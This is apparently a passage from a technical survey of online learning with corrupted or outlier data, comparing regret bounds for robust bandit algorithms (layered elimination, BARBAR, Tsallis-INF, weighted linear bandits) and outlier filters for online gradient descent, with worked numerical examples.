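The regret bound in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* requires the learner to know an upper limit on C in advance, whereas decreasing Hedge does not need one. The paper leaves open whether a learner without that knowledge can match the bound, but shows that retuning the existing algorithm would not be enough.

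## Corruption when only the chosen action's reward is seen

With full information, an expert that falls behind because of corruption can catch up even if the learner stops choosing it, because the learner still sees its losses. Under bandit feedback, an arm can recover only if the learner keeps playing it, and a good learner seldom plays an arm that looks bad. On random rewards with a gap Δ between two arms, a learner with regret of order ln T/Δ plays the worse arm only about ln T/Δ² times, which is about 1,400 plays in a million rounds when the gap is 0.1. If early corruption has made the best arm look like the worse one, the learner has little more than these 1,400 observations of it to correct the error.

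### How a few false rewards bury the best arm

Active arm elimination is a standard algorithm for random rewards. The learner plays the remaining arms in turn and tracks each arm's average reward. After n plays, an arm's average has a margin of error, or width, of √(ln(2NT/δ)/n), where N is the number of arms and δ is the probability of error that the learner accepts. When two averages differ by more than the sum of their widths, the learner permanently discards the arm with the lower average.

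In an example with two arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, arm A always gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B always gives 0.4. Constant rewards keep the arithmetic simple, but the learner does not know that they are constant. Without corruption, it discards B after playing each arm 1,981 times, with a regret of 396.

Now suppose an adversary changes A's reward to 0 and B's to 1 in the first 160 rounds. After the learner has played each arm 80 times, the averages differ by 1, which is enough for it to discard A. It then plays B in the remaining 999,840 rounds. The corruption level is 160 × 0.6 = 96, and the clean regret is about 200,000.

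Algorithms that never discard an arm are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average and occasionally a random one, and on UCB, which adds a margin of error to each average and plays the arm with the highest sum. The attacker did not need to know the mean rewards, and its total effort grew only as log T, times a factor that is smaller for problems that are easier to attack. Jun and colleagues warn that someone could use such an attack to promote or obstruct a particular medical treatment.

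### Layers that learn at different speeds

Corruption of total size C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can correct for it by adding C/n to the width. Lykouris and colleagues show that, for two arms, the regret is then of order ln T/Δ + C. The added width increases regret even if no rewards are corrupted.

Their main algorithm does not need to know the corruption level C. It runs about log₂ T copies of arm elimination, called layers, and in each round draws one at random, with probability 2^(−ℓ) for layer ℓ. Only that layer chooses an arm and records the reward. Layer 5 therefore receives about 1/32 of the rewards and, if the attacker cannot predict the draw, 1/32 of the corruption on average. The expected corruption in each layer from about log₂ C upwards is then only a constant. A slightly larger confidence width, √(L/n) + L/n with L = ln(4NT log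 T/δ), is enough to account for this corruption. Higher-numbered layers are more reliable, so when one of them discards an arm, all lower-numbered layers discard it too.

The next table compares clean regret for the two arms above. The second attack makes the same changes as the first but lasts 800 rounds. The layered figures assume that the learner draws each layer exactly as often as expected.

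| Corruption | Arm elimination | Width enlarged for C = 480 | Layered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 396 | about 1,800 | about 4,700 |
| First 160 rounds, C = 96 | about 200,000 | about 1,900 | about 4,900 |
| First 800 rounds, C = 480 | about 200,000 | about 2,400 | about 7,600 |

The short attack makes no layer discard A. In the long attack, layer 1 gets about 400 of the corrupted rounds and discards A. Layer 2 gets about 200, too few to make it discard A because its margins are wider. It slowly collects true rewards and discards B around round 30,700, which also removes B from layer 1. Layer 1 then has no arms left, so the learner plays layer 2's choice, A, whenever it draws layer 1.

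The delay before layer 2 corrects layer 1 explains why C multiplies the rest of the bound. The fastest layer that withstands corruption C runs about once in C rounds and needs on the order of ln T/Δ² plays to discard a bad arm. The faster layers can go on playing that arm for C ln T/Δ² rounds, at a cost of Δ each, so the regret is of order C ln T/Δ. For N arms with gaps Δᵢ, the bound that Lykouris and colleagues prove, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

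Σᵢ [NC ln(NT/δ) + ln T] × ln(NT/δ)/Δᵢ,

where the sum covers every arm except the best. They also show that the C in each term can be replaced by the corruption of arm i or of the best arm, whichever is larger, so an attack on a third arm does not increase that term.

### From a product to a sum

Gupta and colleagues replaced the product with a sum. Their algorithm, BARBAR, divides the game into epochs of increasing length and never discards an arm. At the start of each epoch, it estimates every arm's gap using only the previous epoch's rewards. It then draws arms at random with probabilities that stay fixed for the epoch, set so that an arm with estimated gap Δ̂ has an expected number of plays proportional to 1/Δ̂². Even the arms that look worst get a few plays, so the algorithm can later correct its estimate of a good arm that corruption made look bad.

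Choosing arms at random protects rarely played arms from corruption. Suppose an arm gets 100 plays in an epoch of 10,000 rounds, and an attacker changes its reward by a total of 50 without knowing when the learner will play it. About one hundredth of that corruption reaches the learner, so the arm's average reward shifts by about 0.005. An attacker who could target just the 100 plays would shift it by 0.5.

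With probability at least 1 − δ, the clean regret is of order

NC + Σᵢ (ln T/Δᵢ) × ln(N ln T/δ).

The factor N in the first term comes from the epoch lengths. Corruption of size C in an epoch shifts the estimates by about C divided by the epoch's length, and the learner may then act on those estimates for an epoch up to 4N times as long. The effect of old corruption on the gap estimates shrinks by a factor of eight with each further epoch. Gupta and colleagues construct a case in which BARBAR's regret is of order NC, so a sharper analysis of the algorithm would not remove the N.

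With N = 10 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and gaps of √(N/T), or about 0.003, regret of order √(NT), or about 3,200, is unavoidable even without corruption. BARBAR's bound stays within that order up to a corruption of about C = 316. The layered algorithm's bound is already worse at C = 1. However, BARBAR's constants are large. In the two-arm example, the first epoch alone lasts about 21,000 rounds, during which the learner plays both arms equally often and adds about 2,100 to its regret.

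Gupta and colleagues asked whether the factor N can be avoided in general when C is unknown. Later variants of BARBAR removed it and have regret of order C + Σᵢ ln² T/Δᵢ, according to *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*.

### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin's Tsallis-INF has neither layers nor epochs, and resembles Hedge with a different formula for the weights. The learner keeps an estimated total loss L̂ᵢ for each arm. When it draws arm i with probability wᵢ and sees a loss ℓ, it adds ℓ/wᵢ to L̂ᵢ and leaves the other estimates alone. The next probabilities are

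wᵢ = 4 / [η²(L̂ᵢ − x)²],

with η = 2/√t in round t. The number x, which lies below all the estimates, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The learner finds it by Newton's method, starting from the previous round's value, and Zimmert and Seldin report that very few steps suffice. Each step takes a number of operations proportional to N, and the learner needs neither C nor the horizon.

On random losses, a worse arm trails by about Δt after t rounds, so Tsallis-INF plays it with probability about 4/[(4/t)(Δt)²] = 1/(Δ²t). Summed over T rounds, this gives the ln T/Δ² plays that a learner needs to distinguish the arms. Hedge's exponential weights fall much faster. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and t = 100,000, Tsallis-INF still plays the worse arm about once in a thousand rounds, while the decreasing Hedge of the previous section would play it with probability about 10^(−23). Such a small weight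 is harmless with full information, but under bandit feedback the learner would never try the arm again.

The self-bounding constraint gives the bound in a few lines. Without lower-order terms, Zimmert and Seldin's general analysis limits regret to 2 Σₜ √(w/t) for two arms, where w is the probability of the worse arm in round t. The constraint says that regret is at least Σₜ Δw − C. Doubling the upper limit and subtracting the lower one leaves

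regret ≤ Σₜ [4√(w/t) − Δw] + C.

Whatever the value of w, the bracket is at most 4/(Δt), so the sum is at most about 4 ln T/Δ. Subtracting a smaller multiple of the constraint improves the dependence on C when C is large, and for N arms with the same gap the regret is of order

N ln T/Δ + √(CN ln T/Δ).

Tsallis-INF also has a regret of at most 4√(NT) + 1 on any losses, without an additional logarithm.

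Unlike several bounds in the previous section, this one is useful at ordinary horizons. With all constants included and C replaced by 2C for corrupted losses, it limits regret on the corrupted losses in the two-arm example to 406 without corruption, 598 at C = 96 and about 1,210 at C = 480. By the 2C rule, clean regret under the long attack is at most about 2,170. The layered algorithm's regret was about 7,600, and even the version that knew C had about 2,400.

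Ito proved a lower bound of order N/Δ + √(CN/Δ), capped at √(NT), using the same gap-narrowing attack as for experts. The upper bound is larger by a factor of ln T in the first term and √(ln T) in the second, or about 14 and 3.7 at a million rounds. Ito conjectures that Tsallis-INF is optimal up to a constant and that a stronger lower bound is possible for learners that do well on every random problem.

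Lykouris and colleagues showed that any algorithm with regret of order ln T/Δ on random rewards must, for some corruption levels, suffer corrupted-loss regret of order C with constant probability. Zimmert and Seldin's square-root dependence on C is compatible with this result because their analysis bounds expected regret, in which runs with very negative regret can offset runs with very high regret. A user who runs the algorithm only once may prefer a guarantee that holds with high probability, such as those for the layered algorithm and BARBAR.

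Zimmert and Seldin simulated random losses with means close to 0.5 and found that Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling. They also built an environment in which the actions' mean losses change over time but the gaps between them stay fixed. The regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to T in this environment, while the regret of Tsallis-INF grew only logarithmically. The earlier guarantee for Thompson sampling on adversarial losses assumed full information, so it does not apply to this bandit version.

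*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) analyses a still simpler rule, SAMBA, which stores only the current probabilities. A reward R from an arm other than the current favourite multiplies that arm's probability by 1 + αR, and a reward from the favourite lowers the probabilities of all the others. The clean regret is of order N ln T/Δ + C/Δ with C unknown, and each round takes order N operations. The corruption term exceeds the order-C lower bound the paper cites by a factor of 1/Δ, although the paper calls the regret asymptotically optimal. The step size α must be below Δ/(r* − Δ), where r* is the best arm's mean reward, so choosing α requires some knowledge of the gap. In the two-arm example, α must be below 0.5.

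The paper objects that Tsallis-INF must solve an optimization problem in every round to an accuracy that depends on T. This is a fair point about exact operation counts, but the problem has only one unknown, x. SAMBA's regret bound is no better in order than that of Tsallis-INF, whose clean regret is of order N ln T/Δ + C.

### The price of an unknown corruption level

These guarantees all assume an oblivious attacker, who must act before the learner draws its arm. Against a targeted attacker, no learner can have low regret on uncorrupted rewards and also withstand an unknown amount of corruption.

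In the first situation, nobody corrupts the rewards. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and arm B does so with probability 0.5. Each play of A adds 0.1 to the expected regret, so a learner with expected regret R plays A about 10R times. In the second situation, A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, but whenever the learner plays A and the reward is 1, the attacker changes it to 0 with probability one third. The learner sees the same reward probabilities as in the first situation, so it again plays A only about 10R times, even though A is now the better arm.

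Each play of A requires 0.2 of corruption on average, so the whole attack requires about 2R. With R = 500 and a million rounds, the total corruption is about 1,000 and the learner's clean regret is about 99,500. An oblivious attacker would have to falsify A's reward in every round, whether or not the learner played it, which would require about 200,000 of corruption.

A learner that does better on uncorrupted data can be misled with less corruption. If R grows as log T, so does the corruption needed, as Jun and colleagues found for UCB. More generally, *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, with total corruption that also grows more slowly than T. This includes algorithms designed for fully adversarial rewards, because their guarantee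 applies to the corrupted rewards, under which the target arm is the best.

A learner that knows an upper bound on C can defend itself by playing A until the attacker's budget runs out, which takes about 5C plays in the example. If A is the worse arm, these plays add about C/2 to the regret even without corruption. If C is unknown, the learner has to guess it. A guess of √T keeps a regret bound of order √T at the same order, but it protects the learner only while the true corruption stays below √T.

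### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d features, and its mean reward is the inner product of x with an unknown parameter vector. Observing one action's reward therefore gives information about other actions. If the set of available actions can change from round to round, the problem is called a linear contextual bandit. Without corruption, the optimal regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors.

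He and colleagues reached regret of order d√T + dC in 2022 against a targeted attacker with known C. As Di and Gu describe it, their algorithm weights each observation according to its uncertainty. The uncertainty u of an action measures how poorly the earlier data determine its reward. For actions that share no features, it is about 1/√n after n plays. Up to logarithmic factors, the weight is

weight = min(1, √d/(Cu)).

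With d = 4 and C = 20, an action with the equivalent of four full observations has an uncertainty of 0.5, and its next observation gets a weight of 0.2. After 400 observations the uncertainty is 0.05, and new observations count in full. The weight depends only on the action, so a corrupted reward cannot change its own weight, whereas the weighted Kalman filter in an earlier section lowered the weight of surprising readings.

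This formula gives the bound because it limits how far corruption can move the estimate. A corrupted reward moves the estimate by at most its weight times its uncertainty times the size of the corruption. The weight times the uncertainty is at most √d/C, so total corruption C moves the estimate by at most √d. Noise already causes an error of that order, so the learner's margin of error for an action is still of order √d × u.

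The regret in each round is at most of the order of this margin. For any sequence of actions, the sum of weight × u² over all rounds is at most of order d, up to a logarithmic factor. In the rounds with full weight, u therefore sums to at most √(dT), which contributes √d × √(dT) = d√T to the regret. In the other rounds, weight × u² equals u√d/C, so u sums to at most C√d, which contributes √d × C√d = dC.

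A matching lower bound shows that the factor d in the corruption term is unavoidable. Suppose d actions share no features, and one is better than the rest by Δ. Whenever the learner plays the best action, the attacker uses Δ of its budget C to make the reward look like the others. The learner cannot tell the actions apart, so it plays the best one only once in d rounds on average, and the attacker's budget lasts for dC/Δ rounds. The learner loses Δ in nearly all of these rounds, for a total of about dC. An oblivious attacker has to corrupt the best action's reward in every round, so its budget runs out after C/Δ rounds.

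Di and Gu credit the proof of this lower bound to Bogunovic and colleagues (2021), whose own algorithm had a corruption term of order d^(3/2) × C. At d = 25, d^(3/2) × C is 125 per unit of corruption, compared with 25 for d × C. He and colleagues' bound matches the lower bounds for both terms up to logarithmic factors, so later work has extended it to harder settings.

### Heavy tails, adversarial rewards and contexts

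Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, combine targeted corruption with heavy-tailed noise. They assume only that the (1+ε)-th moment of the noise is bounded, for some ε between 0 and 1. Their algorithm uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme reward has a limited pull on the estimate. Before computing the loss, the learner divides each error by a scale that grows with C and with the action's uncertainty, which has much the same effect as He and colleagues' weights. If C and the noise moments are known and the moments share a fixed bound, the regret is, up to logarithms, of order

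d × T^(1/(1+ε)) + d × T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) × max(1, C).

When ε = 1, this is the familiar d√T + dC. When ε = 0.5, the first term grows as T^(2/3) and the factor on C as T^(1/6), so over a million rounds both terms are ten times as large as at ε = 1. Each unit of corruption adds more to the bound because corruption is harder to recognise among noise that already contains extreme values.

An earlier algorithm by Yu and colleagues (2025) covered only ε = 1 and refitted its estimate to all past data in every round, which took computation of order t log T in round t. Tani and Futami update the previous estimate instead, so the computation per round does not grow with t. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than T when C and the noise moments are unknown. Any such guarantee can cover only a limited amount of targeted corruption, by the argument about the two situations.

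Di and Gu consider both a targeted attacker and an adversary that chooses a new parameter vector in every round. Their algorithm, CRW-FTRL, assigns each action a number called a radius and never lowers it. An estimate's sensitivity to corruption depends on this radius instead of on the action's probability, so the attacker can no longer multiply its effect by waiting for rare actions. The rule that sets the probabilities also uses the radii, in a way that cancels both the bias from corruption and the estimation error.

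For N actions, the clean regret is with high probability of order √(dT ln N) + dC, up to logarithmic factors. For general action sets, it is of order d√T + dC. The best earlier bound, by Liu and colleagues (2024), had √(d³T) in place of d√T. With d = 25 and a million rounds, the new bound lowers this term from 125,000 to 25,000, ignoring constants. The learner must know C and T, and for a general action set it must also replace the set with a grid whose size grows exponentially with d. The result settles the achievable rate, but Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can attain it.

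*Taming the Monster Every Context* is mainly about computation, and it allows rewards to depend on contexts and actions in complicated ways. Its learner uses an offline regression oracle, which is any standard routine that fits a reward function to a batch of data. At the start of each epoch, the learner runs this routine on data from the previous epoch only. It then chooses action probabilities that favour high predicted rewards but still provide enough data on the other actions. It makes on the order of log T calls to the routine, or log log T if T is known, whereas an earlier general method needed on the order of T. Choosing the probabilities can be a hard optimization problem for general reward functions, so the paper derives tractable versions for several special cases.

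The paper's theorem extends to corrupted rewards, with an effect that depends on how much the corruption raises the oracle's error. If the oracle fits by least squares, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and M of the n rewards in an epoch are false, a rough calculation shows that the mean squared error rises by at most order M/n. By the same calculation, with F candidate reward functions and N actions, the usual regret of √(NT ln F) becomes about √(NT(ln F + M)), provided the learner accounts for M when setting its exploration rate. With N = 10, ln F = 10 and a million rounds, 100 false rewards raise this from 10,000 to about 33,000. Ordinary least squares is therefore a weak defence here, since an additive term of order NM would have been only 1,000.

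### Corrupted preferences

In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a person two options and sees only which one the person prefers, not a numerical reward. Zimmert and Seldin run two copies of Tsallis-INF against each other, each choosing one of the options. They prove that this method achieves the optimal order of regret for both random and adversarial preferences, if every option has a numerical utility that determines how often it wins.

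For linear problems, Di and colleagues extended He and colleagues' uncertainty weights to dueling bandits in 2025. The distinction between oblivious and targeted corruption is especially important with human raters because they see both options before answering. A malicious rater is therefore a targeted attacker and can save false answers for the comparisons that matter most. If the learner has no limit on the number of false answers, the argument about the two situations also applies.

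## Outliers of unlimited size

In the last two sections, most corrupted losses and rewards stayed within a fixed range, so one bad round could do only limited damage. But a broken sensor or a malicious user can send a number of any size. Most bounds in this section therefore depend on k, the number of outlier rounds, and limit inlier regret, which is the regret summed over all other rounds.

### Online gradient descent

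The standard algorithm for online convex optimization is online gradient descent. The learner's choice is a point w in a convex set, such as a vector of regression coefficients. The gradient g of the loss at the learner's point is a vector in the direction of steepest increase, and its length is the steepness. After each round the learner takes a step in the opposite direction,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ,

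and returns to the nearest point of the set if the step leads outside it. The step size η plays the role of Hedge's learning rate.

Let D be the width of the set, the largest distance between any two of its points, and let G be the length of the largest gradient. Because the loss is convex, the regret of round t against a comparator u is at most gₜ·(wₜ − u). One step changes the squared distance between the learner and u by at most

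−2η gₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

A round with high regret therefore brings the learner closer to u, apart from the second term. The squared distance starts at D² or less and cannot fall below zero, so summing over the rounds gives

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖² ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Setting η = D/(G√T) gives a bound of DG√T, which is 100 when D = G = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds. Zinkevich proved a bound of this order in 2003, and no algorithm can achieve a better order.

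A learner that does not know G can set the step size from the gradients seen so far, for example as

ηₜ = D/√(2 × sum of the squared gradient lengths up to round t).

The regret is then at most 2D times the square root of the final sum. With D = 1 and 10,000 rounds with gradients of length 1, this bound is 200. Adding one gradient of length 10,000 raises it to about 20,000, which is more than the learner could lose on the ordinary rounds whatever it played.

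An outlier can increase the learner's actual regret, not just the proven bound. Suppose the set is the interval from 0 to 1, the learner starts at 0.5, and the loss at each point w is w in every round. Every gradient is 1 and the best point is 0, which the learner reaches after one round with a regret of 0.5. If a faulty reading in the first round instead produces a gradient of −10,000, the learner moves to 1. Every later step is only 0.00007 long, so the learner cannot get back to 0 in the remaining 9,999 rounds, and its inlier regret is about 6,460. AdaHedge has a similar weakness, because its bound is proportional to the largest range of losses in any round.

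If the learner knew the length G of the largest inlier gradient, it could skip every round with a longer one. The gradient descent bound would still hold over the remaining rounds. At most k of these are outliers, and excluding each one can raise the total regret by at most DG, so inlier regret would be at most DG(√T + k).

### The top-k filter

Van Erven and colleagues achieve nearly the same result without knowing G, as long as the learner knows an upper limit k on the number of outliers. Their top-k filter keeps a list of the k + 1 largest gradient lengths seen so far, which starts as k + 1 zeros. In each round:

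1. If the new gradient is longer than the smallest entry, its length replaces that entry.
2. If the new gradient is more than twice as long as the smallest entry now on the list, the learner skips the round and stays where it is. Otherwise it passes the gradient to an ordinary algorithm that adapts to gradient lengths, such as the version of gradient descent above.

With k = 1 and gradient lengths 1, 1, 100, 1 and 3, the filter works as follows.

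| Round | Gradient length | List after the update | Skip if longer than | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | skip |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | use |
| 3 | 100 | 1, 100 | 2 | skip |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 100 | 2 | use |
| 5 | 3 | 3, 100 | 6 | use |

The learner skips the harmless first round because a single gradient could be an outlier. If another gradient of length 100 arrived in round 6, the list would become 100, 100 and the learner would use the new gradient. This is correct because at most one of the two can be an outlier, so ordinary gradients can reach that length.

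The proof that this adds only order DGk to the regret first shows that no gradient the learner uses is longer than 2G, where G now bounds the lengths of only the inliers. The list has k + 1 entries and there are at most k outliers, so at least one entry is an inlier's length or one of the initial zeros. The smallest entry is therefore at most G, and the learner skips any gradient longer than twice that entry.

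The underlying algorithm then has its usual regret bound over the rounds it receives, with 2G in place of G. Up to k of these rounds may be outliers. Leaving each one out of the sum raises the regret by at most 2DG, for a total of at most 2DGk.

The learner may also skip some inliers, and these still count towards inlier regret. Consider the skipped rounds with gradient lengths between G/2 and G. After k + 1 such rounds, every entry on the list exceeds G/2, so the learner never again skips a gradient of length G or less. By the same argument, it skips at most k + 1 rounds with lengths between G/4 and G/2, at most k + 1 between G/8 and G/4, and so on. The skipped inlier gradients therefore have a total length of at most

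(k + 1)(G + G/2 + G/4 + …) = 2G(k + 1),

and they add at most 2DG(k + 1) to the regret. Without the factor of two in the skipping rule, the lengths of skipped gradients would not have to double and this sum could keep growing with T.

For the adaptive version of gradient descent, van Erven and colleagues' bound on inlier regret is

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2).

With D = G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 204 for k = 0 and 418 for k = 50, so fifty outliers of any size roughly double it. The bound remains of order √T as long as k is at most of order √T.

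An alternative would be to run one learner for every possible set of inlier rounds and combine them as experts. Even if a method existed for combining learners with losses of unknown range, this would add regret of order √(kT log(T/k)). For k = 50 that is about 1,600, ignoring constants, while the filter adds 214.

The filter depends on a correct limit k. If k + 1 outliers of length one million arrive early, they fill the list, and the learner accepts gradients of up to two million from then on. Overestimating k is safer, since each additional unit adds only about 4DG to the bound. The filter needs little computation, but it must store a list of k + 1 entries. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) replaces the list with a single threshold and a counter. The threshold doubles after k + 1 gradients have exceeded it, since at least one of them must be genuine.

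### Why the cost is linear in k

No algorithm can avoid a term of order DGk in general. Van Erven and colleagues prove this with an adversary that only decides which rounds count as outliers. In each round, the learner picks a number w between −D/2 and D/2, and a fair coin determines whether the loss is Gw or −Gw, so any learner has an expected loss of zero.

The adversary then picks one end of the interval as the comparator, also at random. Among the first k rounds, it declares every round in which that end has a positive loss to be an outlier. About k/2 of the first k rounds remain, and the comparator gains DG/2 in each of them. In the later rounds its expected loss is zero. The learner cannot tell in advance which end the adversary will favour, so its expected inlier regret is

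k/2 × DG/2 = DGk/4.

All gradients in this example have the same length, so a filter based on length cannot find the outliers. The losses are also independent draws from one distribution, so the linear term remains even with random data if an adversary can choose the outliers after seeing the data. For D = G = 1 and k = 50, the lower bound is only 12.5, so the constant in the upper bound may be far from optimal.

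The term also remains when the losses are curved. A loss is strongly convex with curvature σ if it lies above each of its tangents by at least σ/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. For such losses, gradient descent with step size 1/(σt) has regret of order (G²/σ) ln T without outliers. The filter adds a term of order G²k/σ if gradients at the comparator are not much larger than G. The regret therefore stays of the same order only if there are at most about ln T outliers.

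The matching lower bound uses squared error. The adversary sets the target to a random end of the interval in each of the first k rounds, and to one fixed end, also picked at random, in all later rounds. The outliers are the early rounds with the opposite target. The comparator at the fixed end has zero loss in every inlier round, while the learner has to guess during the first k rounds. Since the distribution of targets changes after round k, this argument does not cover strongly convex losses drawn independently from one distribution.

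### Outliers as a fixed share of the data

If one round in ten is an outlier, k is T/10 and the bound for the top-k filter grows in proportion to T. Van Erven and colleagues show that a learner can do much better if the gradients are independent draws from one distribution, do not depend on the learner's point, and count as outliers only because of their length. With p = 0.9, an outlier is any gradient whose length exceeds the 90th percentile. These assumptions rule out the adversary of the previous example, which relabelled rounds after seeing the data.

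The learner knows p but must estimate the percentile from earlier gradients. It deliberately underestimates it, because a single enormous gradient could ruin the underlying algorithm for the rest of the game. With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, it uses only gradients below about the 84th percentile of past lengths after 1,000 rounds, and below about the 88th at the end. The share of inliers it wrongly discards therefore falls roughly as 1/√t, and the expected number wrongly discarded grows only as √(T ln T).

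The expected inlier regret is at most the underlying algorithm's regret over pT rounds plus

DGₚ × [4√(2p(1 − p)T ln T) + (13/3)(ln T)² + 3],

where Gₚ is the percentile. The table compares the two filters when a tenth of the rounds are outliers and the ordinary gradients have length at most 1, again with D = 1. It ignores chance variation in the number of outliers.

| Rounds | Bound for the top-k filter | Per round | Bound for the percentile filter | Per round |
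|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,267 | 0.43 | 1,075 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 402,636 | 0.40 | 9,035 | 0.009 |

The method also works for many linear prediction problems, including logistic regression, when the input vectors are random and the outliers are the rounds with the longest inputs, even if an adversary chooses the labels. Van Erven and colleagues leave open whether a learner can tolerate a fixed share of outliers when the gradients or inputs are not random.

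### From inlier regret to a risk bound

In Huber's contamination model, each observation is an outlier with probability ε and otherwise comes from the distribution of interest, P. The aim is often to find a single final point with low risk, meaning low expected loss on a new draw from P. An online learner can produce one by averaging its points w₁, …, w_T.

The conversion uses the fact that the learner chooses wₜ before the next observation arrives. Whether that observation is an outlier is independent of wₜ, so the expected inlier regret in round t is 1 − ε times the difference in risk between wₜ and the comparator. By convexity, the risk of the average point is at most the average of the risks. Hence

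expected excess risk ≤ expected inlier regret / ((1 − ε)T).

The outliers may come from any distribution, because inlier regret leaves them out.

To be safe, the learner sets k slightly above εT, so the regret bound for the top-k filter leaves an error that more data cannot remove. For ε = 0.01 and a million observations, k = 10,272 is large enough with 97.5 per cent probability. With D = G = 1, van Erven and colleagues' theorem limits the excess risk to 0.15 with 95 per cent probability, and 0.12 of that bound would remain with unlimited data.

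Some permanent error is unavoidable. Suppose the loss is ξw for w between −D/2 and D/2, where ξ equals G with probability ε, −G with probability ε, and 0 otherwise. The best point is D/2 if the positive values are the outliers and −D/2 if the negative values are. The data look the same in both cases, so any choice of w has an excess risk of at least DGε/2 in one of them. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.005, well below the 0.12 in the upper bound.

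The percentile filter is useful even on uncontaminated data. Some input distributions have such heavy tails that the gradients have infinite variance and the standard theory of stochastic gradient descent does not apply. For one such case in logistic regression, van Erven and colleagues discard roughly the longest √T of the T inputs. This introduces a bias, since the discarded inputs belong to the distribution of interest, but the bias shrinks as T grows. If the probability of an input longer than x falls as x^(−1.5), the expected excess risk falls at least as fast as T^(−1/6), up to a constant factor. This bound shrinks slowly, by a factor of only ten over a million observations.

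### Unbounded domains

These bounds all contain D, so they give no guarantee when the learner may choose any point in space, as in logistic regression without limits on the coefficients. In that setting, the best achievable regret without corruption is of order ‖u‖G√T up to logarithmic factors, where ‖u‖ is the comparator's distance from the origin. To compete with distant comparators, the learner must be able to move away from the origin very fast, which makes even small corruptions dangerous.

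The KT bettor, a standard algorithm of this type, treats each negative gradient as the outcome of a bet. It starts with a wealth of 1. In round t, its point is its current wealth times the sum of the past negative gradients, divided by t. It then adds the product of this point and the new negative gradient to its wealth.

Suppose the loss is always |w − 1|. The learner plays 0, then 0.5, then 1, which is the best point. The gradient is not unique there, and the learner uses −1. If an adversary then reverses the sign of the gradient in rounds 4 to 20, the learner counts each false gradient as another winning bet. By round 21 it is at about 125,000, and its total regret reaches about 263,000 before it recovers. No reported gradient is longer than 1, so a filter based on length would not help. On an interval of width 2, the same 17 changes, each of size 2, could add at most 68 to the regret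 bound of an algorithm that made no correction for them.

*Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* demonstrates the effect in a simulation that uses the same loss and reverses the gradient in 20 of 400 rounds. The paper measures clean regret and assumes that no true gradient is longer than G. Its k can be the smaller of two quantities: the number of corrupted rounds, and the total length of the changes to the gradients divided by G.

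If the learner knows G and k, it first shortens every longer gradient to length G. The remaining corruption can add at most kG times the learner's largest distance from the origin. To cancel this, the learner adds a penalty to its losses that has to satisfy two conditions:

- The total penalty on the learner's own points must be at least about kG × maxₜ‖wₜ‖.
- The total penalty on a fixed comparator u must be at most about kG‖u‖.

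A penalty proportional to ‖w‖ in every round would fail the second condition, because its total for u would grow with T. The paper instead uses a penalty that depends on the learner's earlier points. It is highest when the learner moves farther out than before, and it falls for points the learner has already moved far beyond. For p = ln T, the sum of the p-th powers of T distances, raised to the power 1/p, is at most e times the largest distance. The penalty uses this bound to approximate the largest distance, which need not be known in advance.

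With this penalty, the learner achieves the optimal regret of order ‖u‖G(√T + k), up to logarithmic factors. Its regret against the origin stays below a constant at any level of corruption, so if the origin represents a safe default action, the learner never does much worse than it would by always choosing that action.

If G is unknown, the learner raises its threshold gradually and sometimes shortens genuine gradients by mistake. It also cannot set the strength of the earlier penalty, which is proportional to G. The paper adds a quadratic penalty α‖w‖² in selected rounds, because a quadratic eventually exceeds any linear error. Shortening a genuine gradient adds at most G‖w‖ to the regret, and

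G‖w‖ − α‖w‖² ≤ G²/(4α)

for every w. The same penalty costs the comparator α‖u‖². With α = 1 and about k such rounds, the additional regret is of order (‖u‖² + G²)k. The learner also applies the quadratic penalty in rounds where its distance from the origin has roughly doubled, to cancel the remaining corruption. If it applied a constant quadratic penalty in every round, the cost to the comparator would grow in proportion to T.

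The additional term is at least 2‖u‖Gk, which is twice the corruption term for known G, ignoring constants and logarithms. It can be far larger. For ‖u‖ = 1 and G = 100, each unit of k adds about 10,000 instead of 100. When G is unknown, a penalty of ‖u‖² + G² is unavoidable even without corruption, but whether it must be multiplied by k is an open question.

### When the number of outliers is unknown

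The methods so far need a limit on k. Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *LEARN*, remove this requirement for strongly convex losses. They replace each loss f with

−a log(exp(−f/a) + b),

where a and b are positive constants. This is nearly the original loss, up to scale, when f is small, and it levels off when f is large. Its gradient is the original gradient multiplied by

weight = exp(−f/a) / (exp(−f/a) + b).

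With a = b = 1, the weight is 0.5 at a loss of 0, about 0.27 at a loss of 1, and 0.00005 at a loss of 10. For strongly convex losses, the gradient cannot grow as fast as this weight shrinks, so an extreme observation has little effect on the learner.

As with the weighted Kalman filter, the weight depends on the learner's own position, so a learner that starts far from the right point gives good data little weight. An inlier's regret is at most its weighted regret divided by its weight. If inlier losses can be as large as B, the weight can be as low as 1/(1 + b exp(B/a)). The regret bound therefore contains the factor 1 + b exp(B/a), which is about 22,000 for B = 10 and a = b = 1. Raising a to 10 lowers this factor to 3.7 but raises another constant in the bound from 4 to 400 if the curvature is 1.

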